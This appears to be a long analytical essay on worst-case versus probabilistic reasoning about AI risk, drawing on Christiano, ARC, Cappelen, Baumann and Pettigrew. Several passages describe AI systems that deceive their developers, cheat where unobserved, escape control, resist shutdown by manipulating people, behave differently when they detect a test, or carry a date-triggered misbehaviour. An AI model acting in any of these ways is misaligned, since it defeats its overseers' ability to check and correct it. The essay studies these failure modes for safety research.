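Here *x* is the amount of progress on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and *d* is the difficulty of the problem. The chance of success, *P*, rises with *x* at a rate of *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 when *P* is 50% but about 0.01 when *P* is 1% or 99%. The same small amount of progress therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much in an evenly balanced world as in a nearly hopeless one. So people who think disaster unlikely should prepare for worlds worse than they expect, and those who think it probable should prepare for better ones.

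If 100 independent failures each have a 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. Preventing any one of them lowers the total by only about 0.1 percentage points, so it is worth doing when it takes few resources. Shlegeris considered the terrorist scenario unlikely but thought some people should still spend time on such possibilities.

A reader of the list objected that it merely gives people something to say when others call their scenarios far-fetched. But a belief that things will go badly does differ from a decision about effort, because new evidence about the world can refute the belief but may not change the decision. All six reasons are compatible with weighing probabilities, and none requires maximin. Only the presence of an adversary leads directly to the demand that a deployed system cope with its worst input.

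### Christiano's method and his estimates

Paul Christiano combines the strictest kind of worst-case standard with explicit expected-value reasoning. His 2021 research method applies the cryptographers' approach to AI. It rejects a way of training AI if anyone can tell a plausible story in which the training produces a deceptive AI. He recognised that meeting this standard is much harder than finding something that works in practice, and that it might be impossible.

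He also thought the higher bar could make research easier. In *My research methodology*, he says that inventing one story of how a method fails is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. A researcher can use extreme toy cases, since a method that works in the worst case has to handle those too. The solution may also remain useful even if nobody can predict what future AI will look like.

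The word "plausible" limits the demand, much as a threat model does. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI learns to predict the world by simulating every atom, and people cannot find a way to get from its knowledge of atoms to the facts they care about. Christiano noticed that the story contradicts itself, because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. He changed the story so that the AI instead used concepts unfamiliar to people. The problem remained, so he kept looking for a better method. If he cannot fix any method, he may add an assumption about the world and rule out stories that violate it.

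He chose this line of research for probabilistic reasons. He thought a 25–50% chance of success was high enough to gamble on, and he expected even a failure to reveal simple cases in which alignment looks impossible. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments would matter, so he wanted other people to run experiments at the same time.

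In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan the same year, Christiano measured the danger as the expected loss of humanity's potential. He guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He would put the loss near 100% if people were certain to fail as badly as possible, which is the only case that counts under maximin.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was again leading the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit research group he founded. He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He gave a similar probability of an AI takeover but called the match partly a coincidence. A takeover might happen because developers badly use methods that are good enough in principle, or might be avoided because somebody replaces failing methods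 in time.

Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Allowing for other ways the work might help, he estimated that it would reduce the risk of a takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. That is 0.4 percentage points, or a 1-in-250 chance of preventing a takeover. He considered this an exceptional opportunity. Someone following maximin would see no benefit in the work, because a takeover remains possible either way.

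Someone who accepted all of Christiano's probabilities could also decide to work on pushing present methods further, rather than on a project like ARC. A reader objected that present methods can't "continue" to work, because present AI systems are not aligned. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that nobody could use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. He added that developers could push those methods much harder than they do now, and that this was one of the main arguments against a project like ARC.

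Christiano's account of the danger meets all three conditions that favour robustness. Developers train AI systems to succeed at tasks and penalise the cheating they notice. A system may then learn to cheat where nobody will notice, which amounts to searching for gaps in the developers' checks. A sufficiently powerful system might escape human control to cheat without penalty, and it would have reason to stop people from regaining control. The stakes would then be very high and recovery would be difficult, the opposite of his low-stakes setting.

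*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on his Hinton Lectures of November 2026. He said that an AI resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. The public might be unable to tell whether AI, a government or a technology company had caused the trouble. He also said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. If so, a good average score on tests may reveal little about behaviour in use, because the conditions that lead to failure may never occur in a test.

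Christiano's warning of a "high risk" of takeover within three years came with several estimates, which cover different periods and conditions. In the interview published by Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said that his one-year figure of about 10% would be significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) gives a figure near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. These forecasts affect how much a safety project is worth. If ARC's work removes 2% of whatever risk there is, it lowers a 20% risk by 0.4 percentage points and a 50% risk by 1 point.

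### From ruling out stories to estimating probabilities

ARC's current research relies much more on averages than the 2021 method did. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, starts with a program *C* that inspects the output of an AI model *M* and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else. One process looks for a distribution of inputs *D* that makes catastrophes frequent, while training adjusts the model to make them rare:

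$$\min_{M}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[C(M(x))]$$

The expectation is the probability of a catastrophe when inputs come from *D*. If *D* can be any distribution, the search can put all the probability on one catastrophic input, and the formula becomes the strict worst-case standard. If *D* must stay close to ordinary use, the standard is milder. A worst-case demand can therefore include an average, and its strictness depends on who chooses the distribution.

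Catastrophes may be too rare to show up when developers try the model on random inputs, just as B's fault would probably not show up in a million invoices. ARC wants to calculate their probability from the model's internal structure instead. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 1 in 10¹⁸. Observing it would take about 10¹⁸ trials, but somebody who knew about the three events could estimate each one's probability separately with about 3 million trials in all.

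Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, carried out a first version of this for small neural networks with random internal numbers. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network that passes numbers through a series of layers.) Their method calculates how the statistics of random inputs change from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. They proved that, for wide enough networks, it reaches a given accuracy faster than random trials by a factor equal to the network's width.

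They also tested the new method on rare events, using about as much computation as 5,695 random trials. For events much rarer than 1 in 5,695, random trials give a worse estimate than guessing zero. The new method's typical error stayed below 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

These are average-case results, because the accuracy is averaged over networks with random weights and the inputs come from a fixed bell-shaped distribution. Developers care about trained networks, for which Wu and colleagues have no good guarantee. When they used their method to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. In June, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) launched a contest with the same kind of target, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Contestants estimate a random network's average output,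 and the total prize pool is at least $100,000.

Fear of rare disasters still motivates the work. Wu and colleagues point out that ordinary training may never include a very rare but very harmful event, so the model never learns to avoid it. Conditions can then change and make the event more likely. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random trials on today's inputs would not expose such a model.

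*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a June 2026 account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a possible approach. Developers would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train it until the estimate is acceptably low. This standard is looser than Christiano's in 2021 because it accepts a model with a small enough chance of disaster. But the estimator itself has to be "adversarially robust", since training might otherwise produce a model whose estimated risk is low but whose actual risk is not.

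That may be impossible if the estimator sees only the finished model. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn anything from its code beyond how it responds to inputs. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by watching the model throughout training and recording each new structure as it forms.

The same account proposes to treat the data with much less suspicion than the model. Training has optimised the model to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the natural world in that way. ARC is therefore willing to use random samples to learn what people ask an AI, but refuses to rely on samples of the model's behaviour. This closely follows the expected-value argument, because it assumes the worst only where something may have selected for it.

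The division is less convincing when some of the data comes from attackers. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10¹⁸ chance of causing a catastrophe on an ordinary request and receives a billion requests a day. Over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 1 in 270,000. But that estimate would offer no protection if a single attacker worked out which request causes the catastrophe. To cover that case, developers would have to let the adversary choose the distribution, as in the 2025 scheme, or show that no such request exists.

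## Pessimistic rules that give little reason to make systems robust

People who follow maximin can have little reason to care how reliable a system is. Suppose that building an AI system is worth 10 if it works and −1,000 if it fails, and that not building it is worth 0. If the chance of failure is *p*, the expected value of building is

$$10(1-p) - 1000p = 10 - 1010p$$

The table compares this with the worst outcome and with Buchak's risk-weighted value, for a cautious chooser who squares the chance of success.

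| Chance of failure | Expected value | Risk-weighted value | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −0.1 | −10.1 | −1,000 |
| 1 in 150 | 3.3 | −3.4 | −1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.0 | 8.0 | −1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 10 | about 10 | −1,000 |

Someone who reasons by expected value will build the system once the chance of failure is below 1 in 101. The cautious chooser will wait until it is below about 1 in 200. A follower of maximin will never build it, even if engineers make it ten million times as reliable, because the worst outcome of building it (−1,000) is worse than the outcome of not building it (0).

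Maximin can even favour the less reliable of two systems. Suppose a government has decided to build a system and must choose between a version that fails 1 time in 100 and one that fails 1 time in a billion. Both have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives the government no reason to prefer the safer one. A defender of maximin could break the tie by appealing to *dominance*. If the safer version works whenever the other does, and sometimes when the other fails, it is never worse and sometimes better. Decision theorists agree that choices should respect dominance, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). But if the extra safety work lowers every outcome by 1 unit, the safer version's worst outcome falls from −1,000 to −1,001. Maximin then requires the government to choose the fragile version, even though its expected value is −0.1 and the safer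 version's is about 9.

Maximin does give a reason to limit the damage a failure can do. If spending 1 unit on containment halved the loss from a failure, the worst outcome would improve to −501, so a government following maximin would buy the containment.

### Whether a guarantee can remove the worst outcome

Maximin would allow the government to build the system if engineers could rule out failure altogether. A mathematical proof can do that only if its assumptions hold. The proofs about image classifiers, for instance, cover only small changes to each pixel. A proof about a program may not cover a faulty chip or a specification that left out something people cared about.

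In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) argue that most techniques for keeping AI safe depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. They add that small risks accumulate over the thousands of years that humanity might have to live with powerful AI. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year adds up to a 63% chance over 1,000 years, while a 1-in-100,000 chance adds up to only 1%. That difference is a strong reason to pay for better safeguards under expected-value reasoning, but not under maximin.

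Gardiner's requirement that the worst case be realistic would give people a reason to make systems more robust, but only near the cutoff below which a disaster is ignored. If that cutoff were 1 in a million, cutting the chance of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 900,000 would leave the system banned, while a slight further improvement would make it permissible. Engineers who doubted that they could reach the cutoff would have no reason under this rule to try to reduce the risk.

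### When the worst outcome without AI is worse

Maximin forbids building the system in the example because not building it is safe. Suppose instead that not building it could lead to an outcome of −2,000, such as a pandemic that the system would have prevented. Maximin now requires people to build the system even if it will fail 99 times in 100 and the pandemic is very unlikely. Again, maximin gives them no reason to make the system more reliable first.

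The public debate about AI includes claims that could serve as the worst case for either building or not building highly capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a treaty to stop its development, maintain that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replied in 2026 that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, because disease and ageing will kill everyone now alive unless something changes. He hopes superintelligent AI would bring that change.

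Maximin's recommendation here depends on how people describe the outcomes. If they count only the deaths of people now alive, both building AI and banning it can end with everybody dead, but building it could make that happen sooner, so maximin favours a ban. If they count the extinction of humanity, the two options may tie, because a nuclear war or an asteroid might cause extinction without AI. If they think some disaster without AI would be worse than any disaster AI could cause, maximin favours building AI.

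Bostrom himself instead weighs the gains from building superintelligent AI against the risk of total disaster, as Haggstrom points out in *Full speed ahead*, a critical reading of the paper. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes the abstract, which compares building such AI to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Bostrom concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, though in many of his scenarios he would have developers pause briefly before full deployment. Whether the surgery succeeds 60% or 99% of the time matters to a patient who thinks like Bostrom, but not to one who follows maximin, because the worst outcome is death with or without surgery.

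### An argument from certain failure

A pessimistic forecast can also weaken the case for safety work, even for people who reason by expected value. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is 4 feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her may mean that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

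The three philosophers think AI may be a similar case. Their argument has four premises:

1. People are sure that a safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they expect the world to be.
3. People expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if they adopt safety measures than if they don't.
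4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, because those precautions don't make the instruments or the burglars more dangerous over time.

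Safety measures could have the effect that the third premise describes in at least two ways. Developers may release a system only because they think it is safe enough, then use the profits to build a more powerful one. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests another way. It finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish developers would gamble on riskier systems, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger.

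A simple model shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose the damage AI could do starts at 1 unit and grows by 1 unit every year, and a safety failure has the same probability *h* each year. Counting only the first failure, the expected damage over *N* years is

$$\frac{1-(1-h)^N(1+Nh)}{h}$$

| How long AI remains dangerous | Expected damage if *h* is 10% | Expected damage if *h* is 1% |
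|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 50 years | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| 100 years | 10.0 | 26.8 |
| Forever | 10 | 100 |

If the danger never ends, a failure is certain, and making AI ten times safer each year makes the expected damage ten times as large. But if people need to get through only a few decades before they find a lasting solution or stop building more powerful systems, the same safety gains reduce the expected damage. In this model, the gains start to do harm only after about 50 years.

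Cappelen and colleagues expect some readers to reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. For example, if *h* started at 10% and halved every year, there would be an 81% chance that AI never failed. They doubt that safety can keep improving like this, because people and physical devices can be only so reliable and preventing harm takes much finer control than causing it. Even if safety techniques were usually ahead, they could fall behind for a while, and the later that happened, the more damage AI could do. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can keep AI safe forever while it grows more powerful without limit, but weaker reasons to think that safety measures will do harm in the next few decades.

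Another reply is that we could reduce the damage from a failure instead of preventing it, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues think this becomes much harder as AI grows more powerful. They concede that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber could grab one as she fell. She would fall from higher up but could expect to be hurt less. Some AI safety measures may work like handles. For example, limiting which computers an AI agent can reach might both prevent an attack and contain one.

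Looking only at the first failure is also a mistake. The paper gives the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000, so people should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that AI may be different. They argue that the loss of the village might lead the town to improve its defences, and that seemingly safe AI might attract more funding and bring the final disaster closer.

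*AI Survival Stories* develops this idea with a scenario in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt AI research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues recommend preparing to use accidents, including near misses, to win support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing any one accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban. Using accidents to win support may not work, since they admit that cars haven't been banned even though crashes kill over a million people a year.

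One reader of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues objected that the main safety measure people argue for is pausing or halting AI development, which is more like asking the climber to come down. The objection also applies to some robustness requirements. If developers must show that their current system withstands attack before building a more powerful one, the requirement keeps AI weaker for longer, and the third premise is false.

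### Baumann's worst-case AI safety

The climb argument assumes that a later failure will be worse than an earlier one. If extinction were the worst that could happen, this assumption would no longer hold once AI was powerful enough to cause extinction. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that harm has such a limit, because an AI might enslave and torture people instead of killing them.

Tobias Baumann, who writes about reducing future suffering, prioritizes preventing such outcomes. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, he uses "worst-case AI safety" to mean technical work to reduce *s-risks*, or risks of astronomical amounts of suffering. He wants to prevent AI systems from creating suffering as a means to their goals, and to prevent conflicts in which AI systems threaten one another or people with terrible harm. One proposal is to give an AI a *surrogate goal*, a harmless extra goal that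 anyone trying to extort the AI would threaten instead of something that matters.

This differs from worst-case robustness because it covers only one kind of failure. An AI that crashed every day could meet Baumann's standard if the crashes caused no great suffering. An AI that obeyed its owner on every possible input could still be very dangerous by that standard if the owner used it to carry out cruel threats.

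Baumann's approach isn't maximin either, because he wants to make s-risks less likely and chooses what to work on by asking how much difference extra effort would make. He argues that preventing particular terrible outcomes may be easier than getting AI to share human values. He also expects this work to remain neglected, because companies profit from AI that does what its users want but have little to gain from precautions against s-risks.

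Baumann thought it would be a striking coincidence if the best work on alignment were also the best work on s-risks. A commenter answered that general methods often serve many purposes, just as Google uses the same algorithms for very different searches. Another commenter worried that the worst failures might come from nearly aligned AI. If so, making an AI follow human values more closely could raise the risk of extreme suffering before lowering it. Baumann was less sure, since an unaligned AI could also cause great suffering, for example by fighting other AI systems.

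### Ranking extinction above a chance of misery

Avoiding the very worst outcome can conflict with preventing extinction. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) uses Buchak's risk-weighted rule to explore this conflict. He imagines a donor choosing between the Happy Future Fund, which tries to give humanity a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation, which tries to bring about a painless extinction. The table gives his admittedly speculative figures, with values in years of extremely happy human life.

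| Future | Value | Present chance | Change from Happy Future Fund | Change from Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 in 10 billion | −2 in 10 billion |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | about 99.9% | +2 in 10 billion | −2 in 10 billion |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 in 10 billion | +6 in 10 billion |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 in 10 billion | −2 in 10 billion |

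The Happy Future Fund makes the miserable future slightly more likely because it may make the future long but not happy. Pettigrew adds that AI safety research carries a similar risk, since people who imagine the worst uses of a technology may give ideas to those who would carry them out.

By expected value, a donation to the Happy Future Fund is worth about 2 billion happy years, and one to the Quiet End Foundation loses about 2,000. If a cautious donor squares the probabilities, as in Buchak's formula, a donation to the Happy Future Fund loses about 2 billion and one to the Quiet End Foundation gains about 4 billion. Squaring cuts the weight of the happy future from one in a million to one in a trillion, but doubles the weight of the miserable future to two in a billion.

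The donor doesn't have to be nearly that cautious. Pettigrew gets the same ranking if the donor raises probabilities to any power above 1.5. At a power of 1.5, someone would rather be sure of seeing about 35 new species of bird than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none. With his figures, even a power of 1.08 gives the same ranking, and someone that cautious would give up the same gamble only if they were sure of seeing about 48 species.

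On this reasoning, making AI less likely to cause extinction can be bad if something worse could happen instead. Maximin gives the donor no reason to prefer either charity, and would favour extinction only if the Quiet End Foundation could guarantee it.

Pettigrew suspects that even donors who don't mind risk should choose as cautious people would. He imagines eight roped hikers whose leader can't consult them before a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. He infers that people whose decisions could harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among those affected. Since most people dislike risk, and future people probably will too, he thinks this may favour the Quiet End Foundation whatever the donor's own attitude to risk.

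He presents this as a problem for people who prioritize the long-term future, not as advice. He later published the argument as *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, and in the abstract he says he is agnostic about what conclusion to draw.

One could avoid this conclusion by claiming that the happy future is more good than the miserable one is bad, perhaps because it would contain great art and science. Pettigrew finds this a little ad hoc. For the Happy Future Fund to be the better choice, the happy future would also have to be about 600 times as good as the miserable one is bad if the donor raises the probabilities to the power of 1.5, and about 600,000 times as good if the donor squares them.

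Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think the hikers example is explained by a simpler principle, that the leader should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also argue that nobody can defer to the attitudes of future people when a decision affects who those people will be. In their example, a woman could have a child now who would face a 50% chance of an unhappy life and grow up to be cautious, or she could wait and have a different child who would be sure of a satisfactory life but grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk favours the other choice. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Andreas Mogensen similarly writes that he knows of no way to combine people's attitudes that respects each person and also gives acceptable results when the population depends on the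 choice.

These replies don't help a donor who is personally cautious. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that a donor who fears the miserable future could work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. A given reduction in the chance of misery is better if it makes a good future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely, however cautious the donor is. They add that realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as war or a rush to build advanced AI, could leave survivors in misery. This argument depends only on what the donor's money can achieve, so it avoids any dispute about decision theory.

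Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that avoiding risk is different from avoiding suffering. They imagine two planets that have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias. A cautious chooser who squares the probabilities thinks neither planet is worth the gamble. Humanity can go extinct immediately, or wait for a 50% chance of gaining the power to prevent civilisation on the other planet as well as its own. Waiting would cut the chance of a dystopia from 30% to 15%, but it would also halve the chance of a utopia. As a result, if a utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100, immediate extinction scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. Someone whose main aim was to prevent suffering, as Baumann's is, would wait.

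## How the two are confused in arguments about AI risk

Showing that an AI system could fail does not show that it will fail, or that nobody should build it. Each conclusion needs a further premise, which people on both sides of the debate often leave out. Some people who fear AI treat the results of a search for weaknesses as a forecast. Some of their critics assume that anyone who demands a very high standard of safety must be bad at reasoning about probabilities.

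### "It can fail, so it will fail"

In 2023 Greg Colbourn argued on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, for a global moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human can. He asked readers to apply a security mindset, which he explained as Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will go wrong. Once AI is superhuman, he wrote, "All the doom flows through the tiniest crack of imperfect alignment." He put the chance of catastrophe from AGI at about 90%, and suggested that people with estimates below 10% might lack a security mindset.

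Written out, the inference looks like this:

1. A method of training AI could produce a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want.
2. Whatever can go wrong will go wrong.
3. So the method will produce a misaligned AI.

Colbourn stated the second premise, which most people leave out. It is false as a general statement, as a reader of his post pointed out. The reader wrote that looking for ways a thing could fail helps people prevent failures but is not a sound way to estimate how likely failure is. The reader then separated three claims that Colbourn might be making.

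| Claim | Is anything searching for the failure? | The reader's view |
|---|---|---|
| A powerful misaligned AI will exploit any flaw in its developers' safeguards | Yes, the AI is | Agreed |
| A training method that could produce a misaligned AI will produce one | Not unless something steers training towards bad results | Saw no reason to believe it |
| A society with a flawed way of choosing training methods will choose a bad one | Only if somebody gains from a bad choice | Saw even less reason to believe it |

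Colbourn answered that the claim about exploiting flaws was enough by itself, because every AI starts out misaligned. He said that only a tiny fraction of possible AIs are aligned. He borrowed Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison to a lottery ticket, which either wins or loses but doesn't have a 50% chance of winning.

The reader agreed that the target is small but pointed out that developers are aiming at it, not picking at random. The reader added that an AI at the start of training is too weak for its bad goals to matter, so developers have time to correct them before it could seize power. Colbourn replied that developers would have to succeed on the first try with a powerful system, and that OpenAI had spent six months aligning GPT-4 and announced an improvement of only 29%.

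By this stage they were discussing how often people who aim for a well-behaved AI will get one. That is the right question, but Murphy's law doesn't help answer it. The law is a good guide only where something is looking for failures and can find them, as with the fraudsters and the invoice program, or where a small risk recurs so often that the failure is almost certain to happen eventually.

### Shlegeris's mistake

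Buck Shlegeris made a similar error just before he wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, when he treated the AI training process as if it were an adversary. Blocking only some of a misaligned AI's strategies for passing developers' checks achieves very little, because the AI can use the others. But if the danger is that training might happen to produce bad models, what matters is "how common they are, not whether they exist at all".

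Suppose that 1% of the models that training might produce are dangerous, and that ten tricks could get a dangerous model past the developer's tests. The developer blocks nine of them. If every dangerous model can work out all ten tricks, each will use the tenth, and the developer still has a 1% chance of releasing a dangerous model. If instead each dangerous model relies on a single trick, and all ten are equally common, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

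The same safeguard therefore gives almost no protection in one case and a great deal in the other. More capable models are more likely to find the remaining trick. This is a reason to expect such safeguards to become less effective as AI improves, but it is not evidence for or against the original 1% figure.

### The bridge that falls down at once

A related dispute arose in 2021 in the comments on Paul Christiano's *My research methodology*. Christiano had described an AI that deceives its makers and resists correction as "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". One reader found this description bizarre, because they saw such behaviour as the default result of strongly optimising an AI for almost any goal. The reader worried that newcomers would think a company could cause the problem only by adding unusual extra code.

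Another reader pointed out that most possible bridge designs would collapse as soon as they were built, but that anyone who bet on actual bridges staying up would keep winning. The reply was that this relies on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that would stand up, and that nobody can yet do the same for AI.

Both were partly right. A count of possible designs supports a forecast only if designers choose blindly, and bridge engineers reject nearly all the bad designs before construction begins. Whether AI developers can do the same depends on how good their methods are. The reader who brought up bridges accepted that there are specific technical reasons to expect AI to be harder, such as that a model may behave well in training and then change when its circumstances do. Those reasons can support a high forecast in a way that the number of bad designs alone cannot.

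Christiano himself compared a murderous AI to insecure software. Software may be insecure by default, but if someone breaks in, the programmer made an avoidable mistake. Christiano meant that developers should be able to prevent the failure, and he was not forecasting whether they would.

### Why a list of failures is a poor sample

People who apply the security mindset produce lists of ways a system could fail. They are looking for failures and have no reason to record anything else, so the length of a list depends partly on how imaginative they are and how long they keep looking. Treating a long list as evidence that failure is likely can therefore mislead.

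Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little such a list may be worth. If *D* stands for a disaster, then

$$\frac{P(D \mid \text{list})}{P(\text{not } D \mid \text{list})} \;=\; \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(\text{list} \mid D)}{P(\text{list} \mid \text{not } D)}$$

Suppose a minister thinks a disaster is 20% likely. She asks a team to spend a month looking for ways it could happen, and the team finds 50. If a good team had a 95% chance of finding that many when a disaster is coming, and a 90% chance when it isn't, her estimate should rise only to 21%. She would learn far more if the team tried its ideas on a real system. If most of them worked, and she thought that result six times as likely when a disaster is coming as when it isn't, her estimate should rise from 20% to 60%.

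Computer security has a norm that people who report a flaw should supply a *proof of concept*, a working demonstration that somebody can exploit it. In an online argument about AI risk, one participant wanted to hold warnings about AI to the same norm. He said Rowhammer, a flaw in computer memory, caused little panic because the demonstrations were slow and hard to carry out. By his account, the chip maker Intel took another flaw, Meltdown, seriously because the people who found it could show it reading passwords from a password manager.

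Others replied that security specialists often act before they have a demonstration. In 2006 cryptographers held a conference on codes that would resist quantum computers, when the best quantum computer had only factored the number 15. Firefox developers treat some crashes as security flaws although nobody has yet turned them into attacks. A participant who knew the industry explained that they can do this because specialists have turned tens of thousands of very similar faults into serious attacks. That record is a much better sample than a list of worries because it covers faults of a known type and what became of them.

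There is no such record for AI takeovers, and waiting for one would be a very bad plan. A list of possible failures can still refute overconfidence. If a programmer is 99.99999% sure that a program has no serious flaws, a critic can reasonably doubt it without naming a flaw, because so many similar claims have been wrong. But doubting the 99.99999% figure is a much weaker claim than putting the chance of a serious flaw at 90%.

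To turn a list into a forecast, people have to assign each item a probability and decide how the items combine. Colbourn listed four unsolved problems and argued that people must solve all of them: giving an AI the right goals, making sure it adopts them, preventing misuse, and managing a world with many powerful AIs. If each problem has the same chance *s* of being solved, and the problems are independent, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*⁴.

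| Chance of solving each problem | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 97% | about 11% |
| 84% | about 50% |
| 56% | about 90% |

The same list is compatible with all three forecasts. Another reader told Colbourn that he also needed to show, for each problem, that failing to solve it would probably lead to disaster even if people solved the other three. Colbourn thought it was obvious that nobody had come close to solving any of them.

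It is just as easy to arrive at a low probability of catastrophe. *The Basic Case For Doom* breaks the path to catastrophe into four steps that must all occur, with odds of 50%, 60%, 30% and 70%, which multiply to about 6%. Colbourn complained that estimates of this type assume people are fine by default and then list what has to go wrong. He has a point, because anyone who keeps adding steps and gives each a moderate probability will end up with a tiny overall probability. In both cases, the remedy is to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened, or that people have already solved the earlier problems. Splitting the argument into more pieces then makes no difference to the result.

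### "They put safety first, so they reason from remote possibilities"

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, went to a conference of effective altruists and left worried about their interest in AI. Some of them had told him that reducing the risk from AI would matter enormously even if the chance of success was arbitrarily small. Their argument relied on Nick Bostrom's calculation that the future could contain 10⁵² human lives.

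Matthews objected that the probabilities in such arguments are "literally just made up". A donation of $1,000 might cut the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation, or by something like 10⁻⁶⁶, which would save far less than a trillionth of a life. Nobody can tell which figure is right, and he thought the case for donating depended on knowing.

His criticism works well against the people who gave him that answer, and another person at the conference confirmed hearing the same kind of reasoning there. It does much less damage to the case for AI safety in general, which he also doubted. To extend it that far, a critic needs an argument of this form:

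1. Some people want protection against an AI disaster to come before almost everything else.
2. Nobody would want this unless they were multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.
3. So their case rests on a tiny probability.

Critics usually leave the second premise unstated. They also need it when they argue from someone's demand for guarantees, because that person may want a guarantee against something quite likely.

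Philosophers call an argument in which a huge payoff makes a minuscule probability decisive a *Pascal's Mugging*. Ryan Carey, in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, pointed out that Yudkowsky had invented the idea as an unsolved puzzle rather than as advice. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had rejected it years earlier as a reason for working on AI. Matthews had asked whether human-level AI is possible, whether intelligence alone would give a computer power over people, and whether AI might remain a tool. Carey thought Matthews had confused deep uncertainty with deep scepticism, because someone who is unsure about such things should put the probabilities nearer to 50% than to 10⁻¹⁵.

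In Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the tiny probabilities given for a donation's chance of helping. He imagines a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air. A meteorite then hits him, terrorists blow him up, and his charred remains hold a winning lottery ticket, his second in a week. With a couple of further coincidences, Alexander puts the odds at about 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who says that a donation has a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of helping is claiming that this story is ten times as likely as the donation making a difference.

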